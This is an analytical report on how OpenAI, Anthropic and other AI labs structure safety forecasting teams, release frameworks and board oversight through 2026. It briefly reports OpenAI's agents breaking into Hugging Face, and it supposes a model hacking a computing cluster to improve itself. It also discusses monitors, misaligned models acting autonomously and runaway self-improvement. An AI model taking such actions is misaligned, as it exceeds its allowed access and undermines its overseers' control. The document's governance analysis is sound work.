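The Next Web's main objection was that after the change no single team had an overall view of catastrophic risk. This matters most for dangers that cross fields. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might stay under the threshold in each, yet still be able to break into a computing cluster and use it to improve itself. The lead for each area could reasonably approve that model. Separate leads may also come to require different amounts of evidence, and none of them is responsible for deciding whether to shift staff between areas, such as from biology to cybersecurity.

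OpenAI can reply that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group both see all three fields. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, including the guardrails on current products, and urgent problems there would make it hard for her to spend a month thinking about how two risks might combine in 2028. OpenAI hasn't said whether she has her own staff for this work. The critics' point is strongest if she doesn't.

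They also have to face the fact that a dedicated team did not stop OpenAI from misjudging its models' cyber skills. Kolter listed Preparedness as a separate team in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brockman has since admitted the error, as The Next Web reported in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. But the team had spent much of 2025 without a permanent head, so its record is a poor test of what a well-run central team could do.

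OpenAI's belief in gradual deployment has drawn separate criticism. Fortune (2025) asked outside experts about it in March 2025, when Brundage accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said that gradual deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always resemble its old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual release can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them.

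Trager's objection applies directly to long-horizon analysis. Close observation is a good substitute for forecasting when each model resembles the last, but if a new model is very different, the staff closest to the current one have less of an advantage, and the company needs somebody who has thought about such a change in advance.

Chen's point about shorter release cycles is therefore a sound reason to integrate testing and safeguards with research, because late advice is nearly useless. It is also a reason to keep some forecasters out of the release cycle, where launches would crowd out their work. OpenAI could do both by placing its testers in research and leaving a small forecasting group outside. Its executives have argued for integration in general terms and have not explained why forecasters and testers should move together.

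### From the merger to December 2026

In mid-August, Axios relayed a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy restructuring. Some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). In the autumn, the company dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

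David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that the company's approach is reactive, fixing problems once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in layers of protection so that no single mistake causes a disaster. He also said that things moved too fast inside OpenAI for him to change the company's thinking from within. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

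In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and paused some internal training. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have reversed the merger or created a new long-horizon team.

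These delays count against the claim that merged safety staff can't slow anything down. They are weaker evidence that forecasts change what the company does, because in both cases OpenAI was responding to problems with a model that already existed. It introduced the new safeguards after its agents had attacked another company, and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. The better examples of OpenAI acting on forecasts date from before the merger, such as its plans for biological safeguards in June 2025 and for cyber defences late that year.

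### What the sequence can show

| Team or post | How long it lasted | Its leader | Its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 10 months, to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned | Went to wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Resigned | Economics went to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | About 16 months, to early 2026 | Became chief futurist | Members joined other teams |
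| Chief futurist | 5 months, to July 2026 | Resigned | Unclear |
| Preparedness | Since 2023; its end is in dispute | Reportedly no longer head | Leads for three fields report to Jain |

The table could show a company getting rid of its pessimists one team at a time. But OpenAI also seems to build teams around particular people, and it closed two of these teams when their leaders left, which explains the table almost as well. The leaders' reasons for leaving therefore matter more than the closures. Leike blamed the company's priorities, whereas Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and did not claim that his bosses disagreed with him.

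We also can't tell whether long-horizon teams at OpenAI were unusually short-lived or whether most of its small teams are. OpenAI was reorganising the rest of the company too in these years. In the summer of 2026 it lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, and it had recently shut down its video app, Sora. Brockman told CNBC that departures from OpenAI look unusual only because the company gets so much attention. Testing this would require comparing how many safety teams lasted two years with how many product and research teams of the same size and age did, and nobody outside the company has those figures.

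Even a clear difference in team survival would be only indirect evidence of influence. Superalignment's members may have changed more decisions after they joined other research groups than before, and a team can survive for years while executives ignore it. Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff doesn't help much either, because it includes people who write rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

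The Preparedness team outlasted the others, at least until July 2026. It was also the one with a written role in deciding whether a model could launch. Perhaps a team survives longer when the company can't release anything without its work. This would fit the earlier prediction that analysts have more influence over questions they can settle with a test, but one team is very weak evidence.

Neither Superalignment nor Mission Alignment lasted long enough to build a track record in forecasting. Superalignment had a four-year goal but existed for ten months, and Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. A forecast about models two or three years away takes that long to check. Analysts who can't yet demonstrate a danger have to rely on their track record to persuade executives.

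## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

On 11 March 2026, four months before OpenAI moved its safety teams into research, Anthropic moved three of its research teams into a separate unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. Google DeepMind has relied on councils of senior staff. In 2023, Microsoft and Meta each broke up a responsible AI team. xAI planned to make individual employees accountable for particular risks.

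### What Anthropic put in the Institute

The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, especially in hacking. In one project, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), it used Claude to search Firefox's code for security flaws and later tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit such flaws by itself. The other two teams, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, study how people use Claude and how AI affects the economy. In February 2026, Societal Impacts published a study of when and why workers let AI agents carry out tasks on their own. In a passage reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic also told investors that its researchers build macroeconomic models to predict AI's future impact.

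Most of this work concerns existing models. At the launch, Anthropic was still setting up an effort to forecast AI progress and another on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined to lead the legal work.

The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May extends further into the future. Its four parts cover the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how society could withstand them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. The last part is the closest to long-horizon risk analysis. The Institute wants to measure how fast AI research as a whole is moving and find which measurements could give early warning that models have begun to improve themselves. It also wants to design a "fire drill" for a runaway acceleration, to test how company leaders, directors and governments would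 make decisions. Another question is who should have the power to slow such an acceleration. The agenda lists questions that Anthropic thinks its analysts should study, but does not yet include findings.

The Institute opened with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Two months later, Anthropic had around 3,000 employees, according to *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for The Information. The Institute was therefore about one percent of the company, and its members had to cover economics, cybersecurity, law and AI research. Unless it has grown a great deal, it probably has few people who forecast AI progress full-time.

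Anthropic also put the forecasters in the same unit as people who test current models, which gives the forecasters colleagues who know what the newest models can do. But a new model that is good at hacking creates urgent work, and the Institute may have to choose between studying that model and thinking about future ones. A separate unit can still have the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described if its visible work with deadlines crowds out the rest.

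### Reporting line, budget and rewards

Anthropic did not say at the launch whom Clark reports to, but his being one of its seven co-founders may matter more than his reporting line. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its initial public offering, describes a special share that would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company whose only initial members are the seven founders would hold that share. A chief executive would find it harder to sideline someone who shares that control than to sideline an ordinary department head.

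This protects Clark better than it protects his staff, and it lasts only while he stays. OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both ended when their leaders resigned, and a unit built around a founder could be just as fragile. A founder also has strong reasons to want the company to do well. The special share carries no right to profits, but founders normally own ordinary shares too, and the company is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to news reports.

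The budget is harder to assess because Anthropic's launch announcement included no figure for money or computing power. OpenAI had published one for Superalignment, but that team still closed within a year. Clark told The Verge that he had "no concerns" about research funding, as The Decoder reported, but he was leading a new unit and speaking in its first week. The question was reasonable because Anthropic had just sued 17 federal agencies after the US government classified it as a supply chain risk.

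The one large sum in the prospectus is a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic change and AI's effects on society. This overlaps with the work of the Institute's economists, but the money is for outside partners and may not pay for anyone inside the company.

Anthropic also left its Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, outside the Institute. That team handles subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls and energy costs. A forecaster who works for a lobbying team has a motive to produce forecasts that support the company's requests. The separation weakens that motive, although the Institute's findings can still help or embarrass the company when it deals with governments.

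### Where the Institute's findings go

The Institute mainly addresses people outside the company. It says it will study AI's effects from inside an AI developer and publish the results so that governments, other organisations and the public can make better decisions. It also plans to meet workers and industries that expect to lose out. Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, considered it closer to a policy intelligence unit than to a conventional safety team, and argued that its success would depend on whether Anthropic changes what it does in response to the findings.

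Anthropic has promised that the Institute's work will shape the company's decisions, and the May agenda gives two examples of how it could. First, Anthropic may publish data it would otherwise have kept to itself, such as its economic index. This is useful to outsiders but doesn't directly affect whether a model goes on sale. The stronger example is Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative that draws on the Institute's analyses of cyber threats and that Anthropic cites as a case of releasing technology differently.

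The Glasswing example is evidence that the Institute does more than publish. But it involves hacking, which a red team can demonstrate to an executive, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the Institute warned of a danger two years away.

Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda gives the Institute a right to approve, delay or veto a release, so its formal role is advisory. Its work could also influence decisions in a couple of other ways. One is through Zoë Hitzig, an economist who came from OpenAI, whose job is to connect the economic research to the training and development of models. This links the Institute directly to the people building the technology, though the link seems to depend heavily on her.

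The other route is through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. The Institute drew up its agenda with the Trust, and Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important source of information for the trustees. The analysts' findings would then bypass the chief executive and reach people who can replace a majority of the board. This is a slow way to affect a launch, however, because even if the trustees choose directors partly based on a forecast, those directors must still decide to act on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also doubted that the Trust is the right audience, because it looked to him like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

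### A forecast addressed to the public

Clark's best-known forecast is an example of this public role. In May 2026 he estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement, and a 30 percent chance by 2027. He published the forecast in his personal newsletter, Import AI, and based it mainly on public test results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

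One piece of Clark's evidence came from inside Anthropic. The company gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the program about 2.9 times faster on average. By April 2026, the figure was 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Forecasters outside the company lack this sort of information, which is a good argument for keeping the analysts close to development. But the task is narrow and has a clear score, and Clark noted that AI systems had not yet produced a major new idea comparable to the design behind today's language models.

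His central worry was that today's alignment methods may fail once AI systems become much smarter than their supervisors. He also warned that errors could accumulate when each model trains the next. If an alignment method is 99.9 percent accurate, its accuracy would fall to about 95 percent after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 60 percent after 500. This calculation assumes that each generation keeps all the earlier errors and that nobody corrects them, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't predict its size.

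Anyone can check a public forecast with dates and probabilities, which is a great advantage over a confidential memo. If the Institute publishes more of these forecasts, its analysts could build the track record that OpenAI's short-lived teams never had time to build. But Clark's estimate doesn't indicate what Anthropic would do differently at 60 percent than at 20 percent. Without such a link between probabilities and actions, even a candid, well-known forecast may have no effect on releases.

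### Safety work outside the Institute

Most of Anthropic's safety work is done outside the Institute. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, from about 2023, listed six teams that led this research: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. A former UK government official was starting a separate red-teaming group at the time. Of the six teams, only Societal Impacts is among the three Anthropic later named as part of the Institute.

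Anthropic has also had an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024. Its task was to attack the company's own alignment methods and evaluations and demonstrate how they could fail. This role resembles that of the one-sided advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, though the team checks present methods more than it produces forecasts.

Testing and forecasting are less separate than the chart suggests, because the Frontier Red Team tested unreleased Claude models for dangerous abilities in the years before it joined the Institute. When Anthropic announced the Institute's launch, it described the team as stress-testing AI systems but did not say whether the team would keep its role in releases. If the team did keep that role, its test results give the Institute more influence over launches than the Institute's formal position implies.

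Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote in November 2026 that he leads much of the company's safety work. He was responding to a METR study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further by default.

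The Institute's agenda includes almost exactly this question about the speed of AI research. But it was McCandlish who explained the findings and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up, including where the company stood under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Institute may well have helped, but the episode suggests that the safety organisation handles forecasts that bear on the company's safety rules. That would be sensible, since its staff know the rules best, but it would leave the Institute with the forecasts that have no binding consequences.

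A safety and risk committee of the board sits above both groups. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that it had two members at the time of the October filing: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither runs part of Anthropic, so they have more distance from its products than any of its employees, but they also have less time. Narasimhan has a large company to manage, and two part-time directors can't investigate a technical claim without a lot of help from staff.

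### Studying the company's own plan

The Institute's fourth research area is the danger of using AI to develop better AI. This is its hardest subject and the one on which Anthropic has the most money at stake. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as describing a business built around this process, or "closing the loop", and as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

Anthropic warned investors that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk, because the company was asking investors to pay for more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could advance faster than safety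 measures.

Separating the Institute's analysts from product staff only partly protects them from commercial pressure. An analyst there has no launch date to meet, but a finding that self-improving AI is too dangerous to pursue would threaten the whole company's strategy and the value of any shares the analyst owns. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its shareholders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company has warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This status legally allows the directors to act on an unwelcome forecast but doesn't require them to.

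### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has assigned much of its internal review to two councils. In an April 2025 article on its approach to AGI, it described a Responsibility and Safety Council that checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's published AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, chaired it. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures. Google DeepMind may have changed the councils' members or powers since then.

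Unlike members of a team, council members usually have other jobs. They can combine knowledge from across the company, and their advice carries weight because they are senior. But they rely on others to prepare the analysis, and an executive who helps run the company's operations has to review work that those operations depend on. Legg, at least, had forecasting experience. For more than a decade he had been publishing estimates of when AGI would arrive, and in 2023 he still gave it about a 50 percent chance by 2028.

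The laboratory's safety researchers have also done long-range work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they considered it plausible that very powerful AI would exist by 2030. They sorted the dangers into four kinds: people misusing AI, AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend, honest mistakes, and structural harms, which arise from interactions among many people and systems with no single one at fault. They concentrated on the first two, so economic and social effects received less attention than at the Anthropic Institute, where economists make up one of the three founding teams.

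Their plan assumed that AI would improve fairly smoothly as developers added computing power and research effort. If so, tests on current models give useful warning about later ones, and researchers can work beside the people building them without missing much. Robert Trager's objection to OpenAI's gradual deployment, that a new model may not resemble the last one, also applies to this assumption.

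### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The best-known events at Microsoft and Meta are no longer recent, and they involved teams that did little forecasting. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. The team had worked with designers to turn the company's AI principles into product features. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and oversees how staff apply them. It also had Aether, an advisory committee of researchers and engineers, and a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI to review powerful models before release.

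Microsoft removed people who worked close to the products and kept a central office, the reverse of the pattern at OpenAI. This shows that working beside product staff doesn't protect a team from cuts.

Meta took the more common approach of combining risk work with product development. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company argued that this would bring their work closer to the technology, and OpenAI's executives later made a similar argument. Under the Frontier AI Framework that Meta published in February 2025, research and product staff review a model's remaining risk, with reviewers from outside those groups taking part when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. The people assessing a model therefore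 work close to those who want to launch it, and the leadership team's decision is the main check.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in 2025 that it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each major area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Naming one person makes it clear whom to blame. It is also open to the criticism of OpenAI's separate risk leads, that nobody is responsible for dangers that cross fields.

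### What outside graders have measured

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the broadest independent comparison, graded seven companies on 33 indicators in its summer 2025 edition. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI as capable as people. The governance section covered matters such as legal structure and whistleblower protection, which affect whether analysts can speak freely but don't show where a company's forecasters work or who reads their reports.

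SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", and then to 1.7 a year later, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The first cut came after Anthropic replaced some numerical limits in its safety framework with more qualitative ones. That change can matter a lot to forecasters, because a failed prediction is harder to explain away when the limit is measurable. However, the grades predate the Institute and don't depend on where a company places its analysts.

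Anthropic and OpenAI both reorganised in 2026, and their choices differ on most of the five dimensions of separation.

| Dimension | Anthropic Institute | OpenAI's safety teams after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Separate unit under Clark; his superior not disclosed at launch | Inside research, under Jain, then Glaese, then Chen |
| Budget | Not disclosed at launch; Clark had "no concerns" | Leadership controls it and pays for safeguards |
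| Rewards | Staff pay not disclosed at launch; Clark is one of seven founders due to share voting control | The advertised head of preparedness post came with shares as well as a salary |
| Information | Internal data that only AI developers have | Unfinished models and early knowledge of training methods |
| Decision rights | Advises; no approval, delay or veto in its published remit | Glaese can hold up training runs; the chief executive or a designee decides on releases |

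## How a forecast reaches a release decision, and who can overrule it

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, and the company's published rules don't require either of them to follow a forecast. Forecasts have most of their effect earlier, when they can persuade people to build safeguards in time for the launch decision. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, executives have to choose between delaying the launch and going ahead with whatever safeguards exist.

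### From threat model to board review

Suppose OpenAI's analysts expect a model due next year to find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and break in without human help. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, they would describe this danger in a threat model, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves. OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from its threat models, so if the SAG rejected this one, the analysts could keep studying the danger, but no test result would trigger safeguards against it.

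Someone then has to word the threshold. OpenAI (2023) reserved the Critical level in hacking for a model that could find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack by itself. In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with many well-defended critical systems. This made the rule stricter, because a model would reach that threshold sooner. Looser wording could do more to get a risky model released than any argument about its test scores.

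Before launch, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for slower and more expensive research.

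If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with defences, and give evidence of how well the defences work and how much risk remains. They treat malicious users and misaligned models separately. They might argue that the model refuses to help hackers, that monitors will catch hackers' attempts to misuse it, or that only trusted customers will have access. If the risk is that the model acts on its own, they might argue that it reliably follows instructions or has no access to anything it could damage.

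The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. A member who wants a long delay therefore has to explain why a milder measure wouldn't reduce the risk enough.

At this stage, the SAG considers the model's capabilities, the threat model, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. This list doesn't include forecasts about the model after next. An analyst with such a forecast has to rely on the SAG's separate power to recommend longer-term changes or investments that upcoming models will probably need.

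The recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designee, who can accept, reject or ignore it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision.

If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that risk area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A product team can't use a forecast that a rival is about to release such a model to justify weaker safeguards in advance.

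### Counting back from the threshold

A warning comes in time if it leaves long enough to build the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a model's ability is three doublings below a threshold, and the safeguards for that threshold take nine months to build. If ability doubles every four months, models will reach the threshold in twelve months, so work on the safeguards must start within three months. If ability doubles every three months, models will reach the threshold in nine months, so work must start now.

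In general, work on the safeguards must start no later than n × d − L months from now, where n is the number of doublings left, d is the length of each doubling in months, and L is the number of months needed to build the safeguards.

| Months per doubling | Months to the threshold | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | In six months |
| 4 | 12 | In three months |
| 3 | 9 | Now |
| 2 | 6 | Three months ago |

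A one-month error in the doubling time repeats with each doubling, so it moves the deadline by three months if three doublings remain and by six months if six remain. Longer-range forecasts are therefore more sensitive to small mistakes about the pace of progress, though they also leave more time to correct them.

Mistakes about current ability matter too. OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds, so the model in the example could be one doubling further along, which would put it two doublings below the threshold. With four-month doublings, it would reach the threshold in eight months, and the company should have started a month ago.

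An analyst who can't tell whether doublings take three months or four can still give useful advice. Suppose starting three months too early would waste $3 million, and finishing three months late would cost $27 million in delayed sales. If p is the probability of three-month doublings, waiting costs an average of 27p million dollars and starting now costs an average of 3(1 − p) million. Starting now is cheaper whenever p is above 10 percent, so an executive who waits until the analysts are sure will usually wait too long.

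This calculation also assumes that the company would hold the model back until the safeguards were ready. If it launched on time without them, it would avoid the $27 million and the public would bear the risk instead.

The deadline for safeguards also depends on the level of danger. A Critical model needs them during development, while a High model needs its safeguards against misuse only before launch. If launch normally comes three months after a model first shows a dangerous ability in training, people building these safeguards for a High model have three months longer than those building them for a Critical model.

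Approval also takes time. The SAG can recommend an investment, but only the company's leadership can fund it, and the framework sets no deadline for their reply. If the reply takes two months, the three months of slack in the four-month case shrink to one.

OpenAI's 2023 framework made the reporting of forecasts more regular. It required the Preparedness team to forecast changes in catastrophic risk, issue early warnings, and send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board. If the company expected to reach the High level in some area, it had to harden its security by the time it reached that level.

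Under the 2025 version, staff are still supposed to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But it doesn't require a monthly report or make any particular team responsible for forecasting. OpenAI may still produce such reports, but its published rules no longer guarantee that a forecast will reach the board.

### Who holds which powers at OpenAI

Appendix B of the 2025 framework divides the powers as follows.

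| Person or group | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | Assesses capabilities and residual risk, recommends next steps, and proposes longer-term investments | Only advises, and the leadership can decide without it |
| SAG chair | Makes the final decision when the group needs one | The leadership appoints the chair and expects to rotate the role |
| Chief executive or designee | Accepts residual risk, decides on launches, and pays for safeguards | The board may reverse the decision |
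| SSC | Reviews decisions and requires reports from the leadership | Relies on the leadership for much of its information |
| Board | Reverses a decision or orders a different course | Acts "where necessary", which the rules don't define |

Under both versions of the framework, the SAG can't "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a decision by failing to finish its review. This rule is defensible, because a committee that could stall a launch could also stall an urgent fix, and one executive is easier to hold responsible for a bad decision than a group that couldn't agree. But the rule also weakens the SAG's right to ask for more research. If the SAG asks for a laboratory study that would take eight weeks and the launch is three weeks away, the leadership can launch without waiting for the results.

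SAG members serve one-year terms, renewable at the leadership's discretion, which are poorly suited to long-range work. A member who supports an expensive programme against a danger two years away could leave the group long before anyone knows whether the danger was real. Colleagues who lost staff to the programme would be irritated with her, and she might get no credit if it worked.

The board also had a somewhat larger formal role in the 2023 version. The leadership was to consult it when appointing SAG members, and the board was to receive documents without having to ask for them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. Directors who have to request a report must first know there is something to ask about, which is hard when the model doesn't exist yet.

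In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is more useful than ordering the company to withdraw a model already on sale, because withdrawal can't undo what people have already done with the model. But the directors can delay a launch only if they hear about the problem in time.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's members don't work for the chief executive, which protects them from the pressures that SAG members face.

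Employees have less power. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on a model's capabilities, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. An analyst who lost an argument could use the summary to check how the SAG had judged the model, but not to reopen the decision.

### The second framework and the rewrite

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 leaves these powers in place and refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

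The newer document adds another board, that of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union. Its directors oversee the largest risks there. OpenAI presents material changes to this framework to the Irish board and the SSC. It describes their role as oversight and doesn't state that either must approve a change. The legal department manages updates, and several senior people may propose them, including the head of preparedness. If that post is now vacant, as one account of the July reorganisation suggests, the forecasters have lost a named role in proposing updates.

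When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. This requirement could be useful to long-range analysts. An analyst could write, for example, that a safeguard is adequate until attackers can run a hundred copies of the model for less than a certain price. The company would then have a specific warning sign to watch for, and the forecast would stay on record with the decision after launch. But OpenAI writes this document only for models covered by the framework, and mainly for those it has already offered to outsiders. The document covers internal use only in some cases.

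The same framework requires OpenAI to consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves paperwork, but a company that releases models quickly could use it often.

In August 2026, less than three months after calling the *Preparedness Framework* its foundation, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach and would revise the document. As of December, it does not appear to have published a new version, though it has introduced some new procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety reviews between stages of development and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

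These reviews could bring forecasts in earlier, because the company has to assess a model before its own employees start using it. The SAG's role in them is less clear. OpenAI wrote that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the SAG reviews the reports for every deployment covered by the 2025 framework. The wording may just be loose, or the company may plan to handle routine reviews without the SAG, and the rewrite would have to settle which.

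### Anthropic's policy, board and Trust

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two companies' procedures were similar in 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports paralleled those in Anthropic's policy. The main difference was who decided. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer made the decision together. If they chose to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

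Requiring a second signature makes it harder for one executive to dismiss a warning, if the second signer is willing to disagree. Giving directors the evidence before the company acts also solves part of the timing problem at OpenAI, where the written rules entitle the SSC to information but set no deadline for providing it. Neither arrangement gave the Trust a vote on individual launches, and its power to choose most of the directors works too slowly to stop one.

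The board had to approve changes to version 2, after consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the SAG to the leadership, like any other decision. OpenAI's executives can therefore rewrite the rules they must follow, unless the board steps in.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies on Risk Reports, which assess the company's models, the threats and its safeguards together, and on roadmaps for future safety work. A Risk Report can cover several models and dangers at once, which is hard to do in a review of a single launch. A roadmap is a good place for the lead-time calculation. If the analysts expect a model to reach a threshold in twelve months and the defences take nine months to build, the company can publish the month in which work must start, and outsiders can check whether it started on time.

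But the executives could miss a goal on the roadmap, explain why in the next Risk Report and release the model anyway. The forecast might embarrass them, but it will affect the release only if someone with the right to delay the launch treats the missed goal as a reason to do so.

### Two earlier reviews

A review board can have clear authority to approve a model and still learn about a deployment after it has started. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India in late 2022, before the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had reviewed the test. This was before the *Preparedness Framework* existed.

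The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 tested the first version of the framework. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The hurried review left too little time for the SAG to request a slow study and get an answer before the launch, though nobody has shown that the review missed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI has changed its models, its staff and many of its procedures since both cases.

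### Astra in August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI forecast that it would update the framework again before it had a Critical model. It had none at the time. In all three of the framework's risk areas, the rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI thus put off writing the hardest part of the rules, assuming it would have time to do so later.

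OpenAI had some warning, since it had begun preparing for High-level hacking ability in December 2025, when it also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security specialists to advise it (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days, and the update to the framework was not ready.

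OpenAI may not have broken its rules, because it had written only that it expected to make the update, not that it would. It is less clear whether it should have halted all work on Astra. It paused activities that didn't meet its stronger security requirements, but some training and evaluation continued. On a narrow reading, the order to halt applied only to a model that had definitely reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not make that finding until 1 September. But OpenAI had written in May that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that practice, the order would have taken effect on 7 August.

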